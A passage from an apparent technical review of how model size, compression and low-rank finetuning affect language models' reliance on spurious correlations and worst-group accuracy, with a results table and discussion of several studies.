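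They planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data and tested the models on a wider range of examples. In the maths task below, the pattern limited correct answers to numbers from 1 to 5. In the reading task, the preferred response was always "no answer". In the instruction task, the pattern limited correct responses to a three-word vocabulary. Each cell gives accuracy with 10% spurious data, then with 90%.

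| Task and method | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, SFT | 48.2% → 54.6% | 51.0% → 62.6% | 62.2% → 75.8% |
| Maths, DPO | 69.2% → 68.8% | 80.2% → 79.6% | 86.6% → 85.4% |
| Maths, KTO | 71.4% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 75.2% | 87.6% → 82.0% |
| Reading, SFT | 44.2% → 12.2% | 48.2% → 13.3% | 47.2% → 7.0% |
| Reading, DPO | 26.7% → 26.9% | 31.3% → 25.0% | 34.8% → 33.3% |
| Reading, KTO | 28.2% → 21.9% | 29.7% → 6.9% | 34.1% → 31.2% |
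| Instructions, SFT | 39.8% → 33.8% | 36.2% → 33.4% | 39.4% → 31.4% |
| Instructions, DPO | 37.4% → 35.8% | 40.4% → 37.2% | 42.4% → 38.2% |
| Instructions, KTO | 42.2% → 45.0% | 36.2% → 33.0% | 36.8% → 41.6% |

Larger models were better at maths throughout, but they were not consistently better at resisting the spurious patterns. With SFT on the reading task, the drop grew with size, from 32 points for the smallest model to 40 for the largest. With KTO on the same task, the 8-billion model lost 23 points and the 70-billion model only 3. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust overall, but call the evidence inconclusive. In these nine rows, however, the smallest model never had the largest drop.

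The study has 162 trained models, one for each combination of size, dataset, method and share of spurious data. Because no run was repeated, there is no way to tell how much of a small difference is due to chance. SFT also trained for three passes through the data, while the other two methods trained for one.

These are not worst-group accuracies, because the researchers did not separately score the test questions that broke the planted pattern. A maths model that succeeded only when the answer was between 1 and 5 could have the same overall accuracy as one that did equally well on all questions.

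Murray and colleagues measured reliance on spurious features more directly in Tülu 3, a family of open models whose three sizes share the same supervised finetuning data. They added a suspected trigger to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the model showed the associated behaviour. For example, a question in Malay or Indonesian led to unusually short answers, the phrase "Write a Python function" led to code without an introduction, and a character's backstory in a maths problem led to a particular style of solution.

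All three model sizes had learned all three correlations. The strength of the effect followed no obvious pattern with size, although the 8-billion-parameter model was the most consistently affected. Three behaviours are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a 405-billion-parameter model can still pick up accidental patterns from its finetuning data.

A model was trained on about 250 examples that correctly rejected false claims about inventions, such as James Watt inventing the airplane. It then also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Adding examples that accepted true claims in the same format reduced this error. This remedy resembles group-balancing more than class-balancing, because it weakens the link between a question's format and its answer. The researchers tested it on the 8-billion-parameter model, so it remains unclear whether larger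 models need more or fewer counterexamples.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) finetuned a vision-language model on examples of varied spurious correlations. Raising the share of these examples in the finetuning data improved accuracy on unfamiliar spurious correlations but lowered it on ordinary images.

### Compressed models

Compression makes a model smaller or reduces the resources needed to run it. In *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024) tested 18 kinds and degrees of compression on BERT. Their models have only 4 to 109 million parameters, but the study fills a gap left by LaBonte and colleagues by reporting both average accuracy and WGA on test data for the same five BERT sizes, among others. They used plain ERM with early stopping, did not balance the classes, and averaged five runs.

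On MultiNLI, average accuracy and worst-group accuracy (WGA) both generally fell as models got smaller. The same was true on SCOTUS, a set of US Supreme Court opinions sorted by topic, where WGA fell to zero for distilled models (small models trained to imitate a larger one) with fewer than six layers. On CivilComments, most compressed models had slightly lower average accuracy than BERT Base but higher WGA. Even BERT Tiny, with 4 million parameters, had higher WGA than BERT Base. Average accuracy and WGA can therefore move in opposite directions as model size changes when the classes are unbalanced.

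Gee and colleagues suggest that BERT Base overfits CivilComments and that a smaller size acts as regularisation. Class imbalance could also explain why most compressed models improved on the two smallest groups. Both groups consist of toxic comments, so a small model that labelled more comments toxic would improve on both. If class imbalance is the cause, balancing the classes should remove much of the small models' advantage, which would fit the mostly rising trend that LaBonte and colleagues found under mixture balancing.

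WGA depended on the compression method used to produce a model's starting weights, as well as on the model's size. DistilBERT and the six-layer TinyBERT both have 67 million parameters, but DistilBERT had lower WGA on MultiNLI and CivilComments and higher WGA on SCOTUS.

The researchers also pruned BERT Base by setting its smallest weights to zero. More pruning generally lowered WGA on MultiNLI and SCOTUS but raised it on CivilComments. Because every pruned model came from the same pretrained network, this test isolates the effect of capacity on WGA better than comparing separately pretrained models of different sizes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because pruning can also damage useful features.

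### Low-rank finetuning

People often adapt large models by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains far fewer parameters than full finetuning. It keeps each chosen weight matrix W fixed and learns only a correction:

new W = W + B × A

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. LoRA trains r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k, which is far fewer because the rank r is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the full 16.8 million.

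LoRA lets researchers change the number of trained parameters without changing the pretrained model. If large models fail on rare groups because they have too much capacity to memorise exceptions, a lower rank might help those groups.

The existing comparisons don't show such a benefit. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full finetuning, using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on hate speech and two image models on faces. Worst-group accuracy was usually about the same under both methods, and LoRA's rank had little effect. LoRA had lower worst-group accuracy when ViT-Base, with 86 million parameters, estimated people's ages, but not when the stronger Swin-v2-Large did. *FairLoRA* (2024) also found no systematic disadvantage for LoRA in vision models.

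Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They finetuned GPT-2 to classify sentiment and discarded examples to vary the size of the minority group. Lower ranks widened the accuracy gap between the majority and the minority, while full finetuning closed it when the groups were equal in size. Underfitting might explain the disagreement with Ding and colleagues, who report that LoRA could match full finetuning on both training and test data. With a very low rank, GPT-2 may have been unable to learn the task well in five passes through the data.

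Neither study tests the memorisation account properly. Ding and colleagues defined groups by attributes such as race and religion, without pairing them with a class, and Das and colleagues did not build a shortcut with rare exceptions into their data. A model may also do badly on a small group simply because it has seen few examples of it.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, did look at a spurious feature, and reduced the rank after finetuning instead of during it. They split the change finetuning had made to each weight matrix into ranked components and kept only the highest-ranked ones. Across three instruction-tuned language models, this cut the gap between spurious groups on CivilComments by up to a factor of five, while accuracy fell by less than two points. Training with LoRA at the same rank did not explain the improvement, so limiting trained capacity is probably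 not enough by itself. Sun and Troitskii describe the evidence as preliminary.

The Pythia models would allow a more direct test because they range from smaller than BERT Base to 12 billion parameters. One could finetune each size on CivilComments, once with class upsampling and once with mixture balancing, and report average accuracy and WGA on the same test set. One could then repeat the runs with LoRA, setting the rank so that every model trains the same number of parameters. This would help separate the effect of better pretrained features from the effect of extra capacity to memorise.
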